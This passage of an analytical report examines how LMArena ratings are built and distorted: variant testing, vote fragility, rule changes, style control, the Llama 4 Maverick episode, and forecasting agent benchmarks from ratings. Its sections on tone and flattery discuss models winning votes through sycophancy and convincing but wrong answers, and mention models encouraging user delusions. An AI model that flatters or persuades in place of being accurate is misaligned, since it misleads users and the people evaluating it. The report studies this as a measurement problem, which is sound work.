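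On unequal treatment, the company said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. It said it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. It also pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, so the experiment does not prove that the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

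Arena then changed several practices. In its reply, it promised to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. A broader rule, introduced in September 2025, marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that a public list now records every model retired from battles, and that at least 20% of battles involve only publicly available models.

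The company did not accept the study's main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Under the 2026 policy, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating is stable.

The policy also requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. This addresses a problem that arose with Llama 4. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the board was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version as a separate entry. A forecaster who used the first entry would have been tracking a model the public did not have.

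### How two votes changed the leader

Even if nobody selects variants or favors particular models, a ranking may depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the ratings to check the result.

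In the same public set of 57,477 votes, deleting two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both of those votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these affect a rating the most because a vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the actual and the predicted result. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its rating 19 times as much as a win. Even so, for a model with 5,000 battles, deleting one such loss raises the rating by only about 0.2 points. Two deletions could change the leader only because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

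Basketball rankings can be similarly fragile. In the NBA data that Huang and colleagues examined, deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, held up much better. Changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and expert judges explain the difference. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave a wider gap between first and second place.

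Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that deleting or reversing random votes barely changes the overall ranking. They also applied a stricter test, which requires one model to move ahead of another by more than the margins of error. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average, but the numbers were still small. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, for example, it took 19 deletions instead of 2.

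A trend over several years is far less sensitive to individual votes. Deleting a handful of them would barely change the 245-point rise in the average rating that Chen and colleagues calculated. But a few votes could shift the date of a milestone defined by a change of leader, such as the month when an open model first overtakes every closed one. The long trend would change noticeably only if a large share of the votes were pushed in the same direction. Deleting the few most influential votes does not test for such a shift, which a change in the scoring rules can cause overnight.

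### Changes to the rules since July 2025

Arena's changelog gives dates for changes to how Arena turns votes into ratings. These are the ones most likely to affect a trend.

| Date | Change | Effect that Arena reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | A limit on votes from very common prompts, and a filter for chats in which the user tries to find out which model is answering | The limit removes about 10% of votes; the filter labels less than 4% |
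| 23 July 2025 | Less weight for battles of a kind that occur often | Wider margins of error and more tied ranks |
| 17 September 2025 | A filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns | No figure |
| 13 January 2026 | A new data pipeline that applies the filters more consistently | Minimal changes in rank, with larger swings for models with few votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from converted one-model chats count, with two bias corrections | Scores may shift slightly |
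| 12 July 2026 | On four boards, Claude Fable 5's scores use only votes from 1 July onward | No figure and no reason |

The July 2025 weighting addresses the complaint about sampling. Arena says that with it, scores "remain unbiased" however often the site shows each model. In the toy example, weights that make every pair count equally would bring the gap back from 60 points to 20, even if Steady and Coder rarely met. But the weighting corrects only for how often models meet, so the 20 points still depend on Junior being in the pool and on half the prompts being about code.

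The May 2026 change affected both the scoring model and the mix of prompts. Arena found that votes from converted chats favored the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to keep these biases out of the ratings. The new votes also come from a mix of prompts with longer, harder questions and more code. Arena kept these prompts because it wants ratings to reflect them, but in the toy example a shift of this kind reversed the order of two unchanged models.

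The new votes never end in a tie, so they can widen the gaps between scores. A model that wins two-thirds of its decided battles leads by about 75 points if 36% of all battles have no winner, but by about 97 points if half of the votes come from converted chats. Arena has not published the actual share of votes from converted chats, so this example shows only that the effect could be large. If it was, the gap between old and new models would have grown in 2026 even if the new ones were no better.

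The restriction on Claude Fable 5 affected the boards for code, images, documents and web search. The model had joined the first three on 10 June and the search board on 15 June, so about two to three weeks of votes stopped counting. Someone who copied its rating in early July could have a different number from someone who copied it a week later.

The size of each jump matters more to forecasters than the reason for it. If the top rating normally rises by 50 points a year, a rule change that adds 10 points looks like more than two months of progress. The surest remedy would be to recompute every year's ratings under one set of rules. Arena's current code is public, but the company releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders cannot do this for the whole leaderboard.

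Outsiders do have a full history of published ratings, which Arena released as a dataset with a publication date for each entry. Text ratings come both with and without style control, which Arena has since made the default. A forecaster who switches between the two versions partway through a series will create a jump. Even a series that uses only one version can contain jumps at the dates in the table.

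### The model that stayed at 1,114

The natural way to detect such jumps is to follow one model that has not changed, because any movement in its rating must come from the votes, the pool or the rules. But the graphs of scores over time in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* hold Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 each time the company calculates the ratings, so its flat line is not evidence that the votes, pool and rules had no effect. Arena calls fixing the score this way "anchoring", but it only sets the origin of the scale.

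The article says that the method makes scores from different periods comparable, but this is true only if Mixtral's standing among other unchanged models stays the same. Suppose that Mixtral is relatively good at short questions in English, and that the share of such questions falls until Mixtral has fallen 20 points relative to every other old model. Arena would still show Mixtral at 1,114, so the other old models would appear to have improved by 20 points. New models would also enter 20 points higher, so the top rating would rise faster than the models improved.

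A forecaster can detect this problem by tracking several unchanged models. If their scores all rise together against Mixtral's, Mixtral's standing has most likely fallen, and the forecaster can subtract the common rise from the trend. If some rise and others fall, no single correction will work, because the pool or the prompts are affecting each model differently.

Small movements in any of these lines may be noise. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart at the same time and under the same rules. More votes narrow such gaps, so models with many votes make better checks. Chen and colleagues found stable preferences in unchanged pairs, which is encouraging, but their data end in August 2024, before every rule change in the table.

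## How style and tone raise a rating

Tracking unchanged models can reveal a change in Arena's rules or prompts, but not why a new model ranks above older ones. The new model's answers may be more accurate, or they may be longer, better laid out and friendlier. Voters reward all of these, and a single rating combines them. Someone forecasting research automation cares mainly about accuracy, so they need to know how much length, layout and tone contribute to a rating and how much of that contribution Arena removes.

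### What a voter can judge

Someone who asks for a birthday poem can read two in a minute and decide which they prefer. For almost any request, a voter can also tell whether an answer is clear, too long, helpfully laid out or warm in tone.

Checking a ten-page proof is much harder. A specialist may need days, and an error on one page doesn't make the other nine read any worse. An experimental design is harder still to check, because the surest way to test it is to run the experiment. People also often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of whether the reply is right.

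Surge AI, which sells human-labeled training data, claims that Arena's voters skim for two seconds (probably a figure of speech) and never check facts. LMArena says its voters care about their own prompts and include experts whom labeling firms could not hire. But even careful voters can miss an error. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

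Suppose one model gets 90% of hard questions right and another gets 50%. If voters always recognize a right answer, they choose it when only one model has it and toss a coin otherwise. The better model then wins 70% of battles and leads by 147 rating points. If voters recognize a right answer in only one battle out of five and toss a coin in the rest, the better model wins 54% and leads by 28 points. Real voters who can't tell whether an answer is right don't toss a coin, because they can still judge how it reads.

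### Style control, step by step

In August 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. One is for the length of the answers and the others are for three kinds of formatting: headings, lists and bold type. With these terms, the formula for the logarithm of the odds becomes

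ln(odds that A beats B) = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the weight that voters give to that feature. For length, the calculation starts from

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a proportion of the total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled all four features so that their weights could be compared.

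The software estimates the strengths and the weights together, and it can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If models tend to win more often than their strengths predict when they write more than their opponents, the software attributes the extra wins to length. The published rating uses only the strength, θ, so it estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

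The table gives the weights LMSYS found. The last column converts them to rating points for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature, assuming LMSYS rescaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual.

| Feature | Weight | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 3 |

Length matters far more than formatting. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation has an expected score of 56%. This is a 43-point advantage, larger than the 28 points that the much more accurate model gained in the example above.

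When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then reflected part of the effect of length. Any of the four weights can likewise reflect the effect of something else, such as the quality of the answer.

The correction changed the ranking considerably.

| Model | Rank overall, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
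|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most, while Claude 3 Opus rose six places overall. This fits the users' suspicion that some small models ranked high partly because of how their answers were presented.

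### Two ratings from one set of votes

Style control began as an option that leaderboard readers still had to switch on in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By 26 August 2025 it was evidently the default for ordinary chat, because Arena announced an exception to it that day.

The leaderboard history that Arena released includes both corrected and uncorrected ratings for text, vision, search and documents. Both are valid. The uncorrected ratings estimate which model's answers people prefer, and the corrected ones estimate which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting. Each model therefore has two ratings from the same votes, and if some rating did correspond to automated research, it would probably be a different number on each leaderboard.

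The two boards can also give different growth rates. If the leading models' answers grew half a standard deviation longer in one year, relative to those of an unchanged old model, their uncorrected ratings would rise by about 22 points more than their corrected ones, even if nothing else about the answers improved.

A correction for style works best if voters' taste in style stays the same. LMArena (2025) found the style weights fairly stable in votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, but those votes cover only about three months.

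The style weights depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena announced an exception for its search board, where models look things up on the web before answering. Arena had noticed that style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat, so it returned that board to a plain Bradley–Terry fit while it studied the difference. Weights estimated from everyday chat may be just as unsuitable for research plans or experiment reports.

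### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1,417 on Arena, which put it second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that the model on the board was not the one Meta had released. Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private variants that Meta tried before the launch.

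Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and that they often used emoticons. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter joked that the way to win on Arena was to praise the user first.

In the statement Willison quotes, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena added the downloadable version to the board, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd.

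Style control, which corrects ratings for length and formatting, accounted for only part of the problem. It moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, while the released version ranked 30 places below the experimental one. The experimental version's rating was 1,417 without style control and 1,307 with it, but these ratings come from separate fits that may not share a zero point, so the change in rank is easier to interpret than the 110-point difference.

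Length and formatting don't easily explain the other 27 places. The experimental version may have given substantively better answers, or voters may have preferred its tone, which style control doesn't measure. The number of places also exaggerates the difference, because many models on that part of the board had nearly equal ratings.

According to Willison, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later said that tuning a version of Maverick to reach the top had been fairly easy. He said the released version ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for that. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets and blamed early reports of uneven quality on software that still needed adjusting.

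Maverick did better on some tests with right and wrong answers than its rank of 32nd suggests. On an index of seven tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 49, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on a test of understanding long stories, it scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena's voters rarely see a model handle texts of that length, so this weakness may barely affect its rating.

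### Evidence on tone and flattery

The Maverick case raised the question of whether a cheerful tone wins votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published the same month, used an AI model to sort Arena answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a 98-point lead on Arena's scale.

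These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. LMArena therefore added tone and emoji count to its style control fit, which already adjusts for length, formatting and model strength. The weight was then 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Using the same conversion as before, each changes a rating by less than 8 points per standard deviation, compared with 41 for length. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Even so, the ranking changed noticeably. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, and Claude 3.7, whose style is more neutral, rose.

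Tone is also hard to separate from accuracy. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which is hard to explain if voters simply like warmth. LMArena's examples suggest that the very negative answers may win because they are more accurate. Its "very negative" example bluntly and correctly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while its "negative" example gets a simple riddle wrong.

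Liu (2026) looked for an effect of flattery in about 98,000 battles from the votes that Arena released in July 2025. Liu measured eleven surface features of each answer, such as word count, paragraphs, hedging and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and tried to predict the winner from these alone. The resulting formula ranked a random winning answer above a random losing answer 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sycophancy score had no detectable effect (p = 0.72, so chance alone would often produce an effect this large). This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't work, because a score based on surface features can easily miss subtler kinds, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

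Liu then looked only at battles between models with similar overall win rates. Predictions based on style were still right 58.5% of the time, compared with only 53% for predictions based on which models were competing. These results don't justify Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Knowing the models could hardly help in battles chosen because the models were about equal, and 58.5% is not much better than guessing. Models of equal overall strength also don't give equally good answers to every prompt, and the longer answer may have won because it was more complete.

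LMArena and Liu both analyzed answers that differed in many ways at once. A cleaner test would show voters, in random order, an answer and a copy that differs only by an added compliment or a more confident phrase. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting. Wu and Aji controlled the flaws in each answer, varying errors, length and grammar but not warmth or confidence. The evidence that length wins votes on Arena is therefore much stronger than the evidence that flattery does.

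### Did persuasion lift the ratings of 2025?

In mid-2025 the leading models were rated above the straight-line trend from earlier releases. GPT-5 was rated 1,442 against a trend value of about 1,406, DeepSeek's R1 1,418 against 1,375, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,455 against 1,384. One hypothesis is that the models had become more persuasive, so voters chose convincing answers over correct ones. Some evidence for this is that R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

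The person who proposed this hypothesis also listed several rival explanations. The straight line may have been wrong from the start, since it was based on few models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have brought a real jump in ability. Changes Arena made may also have left the new ratings incomparable with the old ones.

The rival explanations look stronger, because the leading models of mid-2025 were generally above the line, not only those that did badly on the delusion test. One would expect a general rise from better reasoning or a change of method, and style control became the default around this time. If the hypothesis is right, the most persuasive models should also be furthest above the line. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 71 points above it and R1 was 43, compared with 36 for GPT-5. These gaps fit the hypothesis, but three models are far too few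 to show whether it is right.

If the hypothesis is true, persuasion would matter most on the hardest questions, where voters are least able to check the answers. Research consists largely of such questions, so ratings could mislead forecasters by rising steadily while research ability fell behind.

### The case for measuring preference

Arena's supporters can reply that what people prefer is worth measuring in itself. LMArena treats tone, formatting and "emotional resonance" as parts of human preference that deserve study. Readers, including researchers, also find a clear explanation more useful than a muddled one with the same facts.

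Length can also be a sign of quality, in which case style control overcorrects. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control may attribute the resulting wins to length and so rate the model too low.

There is also evidence that users benefit mostly from ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated that greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain from improvements in AI models, and for 71% in coding. If votes reflect these benefits, most of a rise in ratings would come from greater ability, although a large share would still come from something else.

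Arena's best response to the problem of easy prompts is Arena Expert, a ranking based on expert-level prompts. It is much more selective than Arena's older "hard" category, which includes about a third of all prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared expert and general prompts for 139 models rated above 1,300, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control applied. It concluded that the expert rankings are better at telling the best models apart. This supports the defense, since differences in ability should show most clearly on difficult questions.

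But harder prompts don't remove the influence of style. In the 2024 data, style control moved GPT-4o mini down seven places on hard prompts, compared with five overall. And someone who can write an expert-level prompt may not be able to check a long answer to it. Wider gaps between models mean that these voters agree more often, but they could agree because the answer they prefer is correct or because it looks more expert.

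### What the corrections leave in

Style control corrects for length, headings, lists and bold type. LMArena said in April 2025 that it would soon extend the tone correction to every category, but the leaderboard history that Arena later released has only two versions, one with style control and one without. Speed may also affect ratings, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time.

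Earlier turns in a chat also affect votes. In the data LMArena released in July 2025, about 30% of votes came after an earlier vote in the same conversation. In these later rounds, both models usually continue from the answer that won the previous round, which a different model may have written. All of Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was much smaller when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model.

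Arena could add a term for each of these influences, because software can measure tone, speed and the source of the previous answer. It can't do the same for errors that voters fail to notice, because a win for a convincing wrong answer is recorded the same way as a win for a correct one. Collecting more votes would not help tell them apart, so someone has to check whether the answers are correct.

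## Turning rating gains into dates

A benchmark with checkable answers catches errors that Arena's voters miss, but few benchmarks cover as many models as Arena does. A forecaster can combine the two by following the trend in ratings and using a benchmark to measure harder work. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through multi-step tasks without help. They wanted to predict how capable the best available agent would be at a given date. Theirs is probably the most developed attempt to get from Arena ratings to dates.

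### A straight line and an S-curve

Pimpale and colleagues first predict a leading model's rating from its release date, using a straight line:

rating = a + b × date

where b is the number of points gained per year. They then convert the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

score = c ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (rating − m)))

Here c is the highest possible score, m is the rating at which a model scores half of c, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is flat at both ends because weak models all score near zero and strong ones have little room left to improve.

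Suppose c is 100%, m is 1,400 and k is 0.02. A model rated 1,300 then scores 12%, one rated 1,400 scores 50%, and one rated 1,500 scores 88%. If the best rating is 1,350 now and rises by 100 points a year, the forecast score is 27% this year, 73% next year and 95% the year after.

Putting the line into the curve removes the rating altogether:

score = c ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (a + b × date − m)))

The arbitrary origin of Arena's scale cancels here too, because changing it would shift a and m together. The unit also cancels, since doubling every rating would halve k and leave the forecast unchanged.

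Pimpale and colleagues caution that a rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it. If changes to the pool or the scoring rules after the fit push new models up by 30 points, those models land too far along the curve, and the forecaster overestimates what they can do.

Although the rating cancels out, using it lets the line and the S-curve be fitted to different data, which isn't possible when fitting an S-curve directly to dates and scores. Many models have a release date and a rating, but few have taken a demanding agent benchmark. All the leading rated models can help fix the line, and the curve needs only models that also have benchmark results. A weak model released late is also less of a problem, because its low rating accounts for its low score.

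### The test on past models

To choose a method, Pimpale and colleagues backtested six, fitting each to older results and checking its predictions against newer ones. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results for downloadable models. Two methods predicted the score directly, either from the release date or from the amount of computing used in training. The other four first used the date or the computing to predict an intermediate number.

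That number was either the Arena rating or a "principal component", a single number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks. The component captures around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

| Method | Typical error (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Release date alone | 0.125 |
| By way of Arena ratings | 0.095 |
| By way of the benchmark component | 0.082 |

Using ratings as an intermediate step cut the error by about a quarter compared with forecasting from the date alone. The benchmark component did slightly better still, but calculating it requires comparable results for every model on the same benchmarks. Leading closed models often lack such results, and their developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used. Release dates and Arena ratings are public for nearly all of these models, so Pimpale and colleagues chose ratings for their main forecasts.

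This is evidence that ratings carry information about ability that dates do not, but it is weaker evidence for the forecasts themselves. The 38 models were open, while most of the best agents run on closed models. The six benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and a model can do well on those without being able to stay on track through a long task.

### The forecasts and what happened

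Pimpale and colleagues forecast performance on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making code run faster on an AI chip.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, so two of the benchmarks have two forecasts. The lower one is for a basic setup, and the higher one is for a setup that developers have tuned for the best results. RE-Bench has only a forecast for the basic setup, because the available results came from tests with little tuning.

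The research organization Epoch AI later published the results for the end of 2025. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares them with predictions that 421 people made in a survey around the start of that year. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and each used their own method to make predictions.

| Benchmark | Two-step forecast for January 2026, basic setup | Two-step forecast, tuned setup | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
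|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best published results usually come from tuned setups, so the 87% and 66% are the fairer comparison. The forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey median was about as accurate on these two benchmarks and far more accurate on RE-Bench. On this evidence, the ratings gave no clear advantage over surveying a few hundred interested people.

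RE-Bench matters most here because it is the closest of the three to AI research. A score of 1 marks the level of human experts, and Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach it around December 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 1.13, which is about 13 months early. (That result covers only five of the seven tasks.)

The forecast's 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside it, near the early end, but was unlikely to fall outside an interval almost eight years wide. The interval extends much further after December 2026 than before it because the time left is the remaining rating gap divided by the yearly gain. A model 100 points short of a target needs 8 months at 150 points a year, 16 months at 75, and five years at 20. If the data are consistent with a slow trend, the late end of the interval is therefore much later.

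Pimpale and colleagues obtained the interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new random sample from the data 10,000 times, each time refitting the line and the curve and recording the date they gave. The spread of dates reflects how much the date depends on which models happened to be in the data. It doesn't account for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape, or that Arena will change its rules.

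They did warn about one such possibility, since nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through larger training runs, and reasoning models were just arriving. Some of the team thought the forecasts were too cautious for that reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports their view. Its index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

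### Checking the line

The trend in ratings has had a life of its own outside the paper. A forum post attributes this formula to Pimpale and colleagues:

rating = 159.42 × date − 321,514.88

The trend gives a rating of 1,406 for GPT-5, with its release date written as 2025.6. The actual ratings were 1,430 for the chat version and 1,442 at high reasoning effort. For 22 November 2026, the trend gives 1,612, 85 points above the actual leader's 1,527.

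These coefficients don't appear in the text of the paper, but refitting its data suggests where they came from. A line through the leading open-weight models (those anyone can download) rises by about 160 points a year, close to the formula's rate. A line through the leading models in the agent data, most of them closed, rises by only about 77 points a year. This slower line reaches about 1,400 in January 2026 and fits the 54% forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The steep formula therefore probably describes how fast open models were catching up, and it is the wrong line to use for predicting the top of the board.

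We can check both with several dated ratings. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open gives the leader's rating for 5 December 2024 in *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), for 21 May 2025 in its 2025 version of that question, and for 30 September in *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025). Google announced the November 2025 figure, for Gemini 3 Pro, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

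| Date | Leader's rating | Line rising 159 a year | Line rising 77 a year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | 1,366 | 1,299 | 1,320 |
| 21 May 2025 | 1,446 | 1,372 | 1,350 |
| 30 September 2025 | 1,456 | 1,429 | 1,380 |
| 18 November 2025 | 1,501 | 1,451 | 1,390 |
| 22 November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,612 | 1,470 |

Both lines were already well below the leader in December 2024, two months before the paper came out, probably because Pimpale and colleagues fitted them to models with available benchmark results, which may not have included the top-rated chatbot. This early gap also weakens the idea that persuasive answers lifted the 2025 ratings above the trend. The leader was 67 points above the steep line in December 2024 and 74 points above it the following May, so most of the gap existed before the models whose ratings the idea was meant to explain.

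The leader's rating rose by 135 points in the year to November 2025, but by only 26 in the following year. The second figure is uncertain. According to IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527 (±10) from 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520 (±5) from 27,193 votes. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the published ratings show a large slowdown.

It is much less clear that the models' progress slowed. The December 2024 rating has no correction for style, while the later ones probably do, and these figures alone don't show how much of the 135-point rise came from that switch. Between those ratings, Arena also changed how it weights battles and began counting votes from converted chats. Easy prompts may also have pushed the leaders' ratings closer together.

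*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that a small step in a benchmark score can represent a huge gain in capability or almost none. Scores put models in roughly the right order, but they can't show whether progress is speeding up. The objection applies fully to anyone who reads the 26 points as a slowdown in AI. It applies less to a two-step forecast, which doesn't require equal rating gains to mean equal gains in ability. The curve can convert unequal steps into scores as long as its shape stays the same.

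The change of pace, whatever its cause, shifts the projected date by more than two years. The top rating, now 1,527, would reach 1,600 around the end of May 2027 at the pace of the year to November 2025, but not until September 2029 at the pace of the following year. The average pace over both years gives October 2027.

### Checking the curve

The slower line gave a rating for late 2025 that was about 110 points too low. Redoing Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts with the correct rating would test the link between ratings and benchmark scores on its own.

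Their published dates allow a rough answer. They forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench for January 2026, when the slower line gives a rating of about 1,400, and a score of 1.0 for December 2026, when it gives about 1,470. An S-curve through those two points, leveling off at 1.82 (the highest average score Epoch AI considers possible), gives a score of 1.12 for Gemini 3 Pro, which has a rating of 1,501 and scored 1.13.

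Ratings did strikingly well there, but poorly on the other two benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues expected models with tuned setups to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, at a rating of about 1,410, and 90% on Cybench around December 2026, at about 1,470. The top-rated model had passed both ratings by November 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast from the date | Forecast from the leader's actual rating | Best result by end of 2025 |
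|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tuned | 87% | above 90% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tuned | 66% | above 90% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | about 1.1 | 1.13 |

Ratings rose faster than the line predicted, but on two of the three benchmarks, models scored lower than the curve predicted for their ratings. On SWE-bench Verified these two errors partly canceled, which made the original forecast look more accurate than the line and curve it was built on. On Cybench the error in the line was larger, and the forecast was too low.

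The calculation is rough because it uses dates rounded to the month and a refitted line, and because the 1,501 comes from a board whose rules had changed since Pimpale and colleagues collected their data. The close match on RE-Bench could easily be luck, since it rests on one model and five tasks. The forecast was also for a basic test setup, and Google may have put more work into its own. Still, the exercise is a fair example of what the method can do. A forecaster who had known the 2025 ratings in advance would have been right about RE-Bench and too optimistic about the other two.

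### What supplied the threshold

The December 2026 date for expert-level research engineering required a value for expert level, which came from RE-Bench. METR, an organization that tests AI models, built the benchmark and had human experts attempt the tasks. On each task, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level set by the experts. METR averages the scores over the seven tasks.

Working backward from the forecast would put expert level at a rating of about 1,470, but the same method gives a different rating for every benchmark, and even for the same benchmark with different software around the model.

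| Milestone | Forecast date | Rating on the slower line at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, tuned setup | March 2026 | about 1,410 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, basic setup | January 2028 | about 1,550 |
| 90% on Cybench, tuned setup | December 2026 | about 1,470 |
| 90% on Cybench, basic setup | June 2027 | about 1,510 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench, basic setup | December 2026 | about 1,470 |

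On SWE-bench Verified, tuning the setup is worth about 140 rating points. Voters on the text leaderboard judge the model's chat answers and never see that setup, so collecting more votes wouldn't measure the difference. If better tools let next year's agents do more with the same model, agents will reach a given milestone at a lower rating.

RE-Bench is a better target for the forecast than a bare rating because it has a meaning outside Arena. But reaching that target would still fall short of automating AI research. Epoch AI points out that the tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The task designers have also already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success, which is often the hard part of research.

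The average can also hide weaknesses. The highest possible scores on the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53. A model that reached the maximum on the two tasks where it is highest would need to average only 0.39 on the other five to score 1.0 overall, so it would count as expert-level despite being far worse than the experts at most of the tasks.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research and development among four areas where the company thinks severe risks are most likely to arise. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported further gains in this area for Gemini 3.1 Pro but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the company's threshold, even though its predecessor had already scored above expert level on RE-Bench.

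### Bets on round numbers

Chess programs gained about 400 rating points a decade from the 1960s onward, and human champions had ratings on a comparable scale, so anyone could extend the trend to the year when a program would match them. But no human researcher has a rating on Arena's text board, and no published forecast appears to name a rating at which AI research becomes automated. *I tried to plot AGI on the same Elo scale*, by endolith, comes closest by adding an imaginary "ideal model" to the votes.

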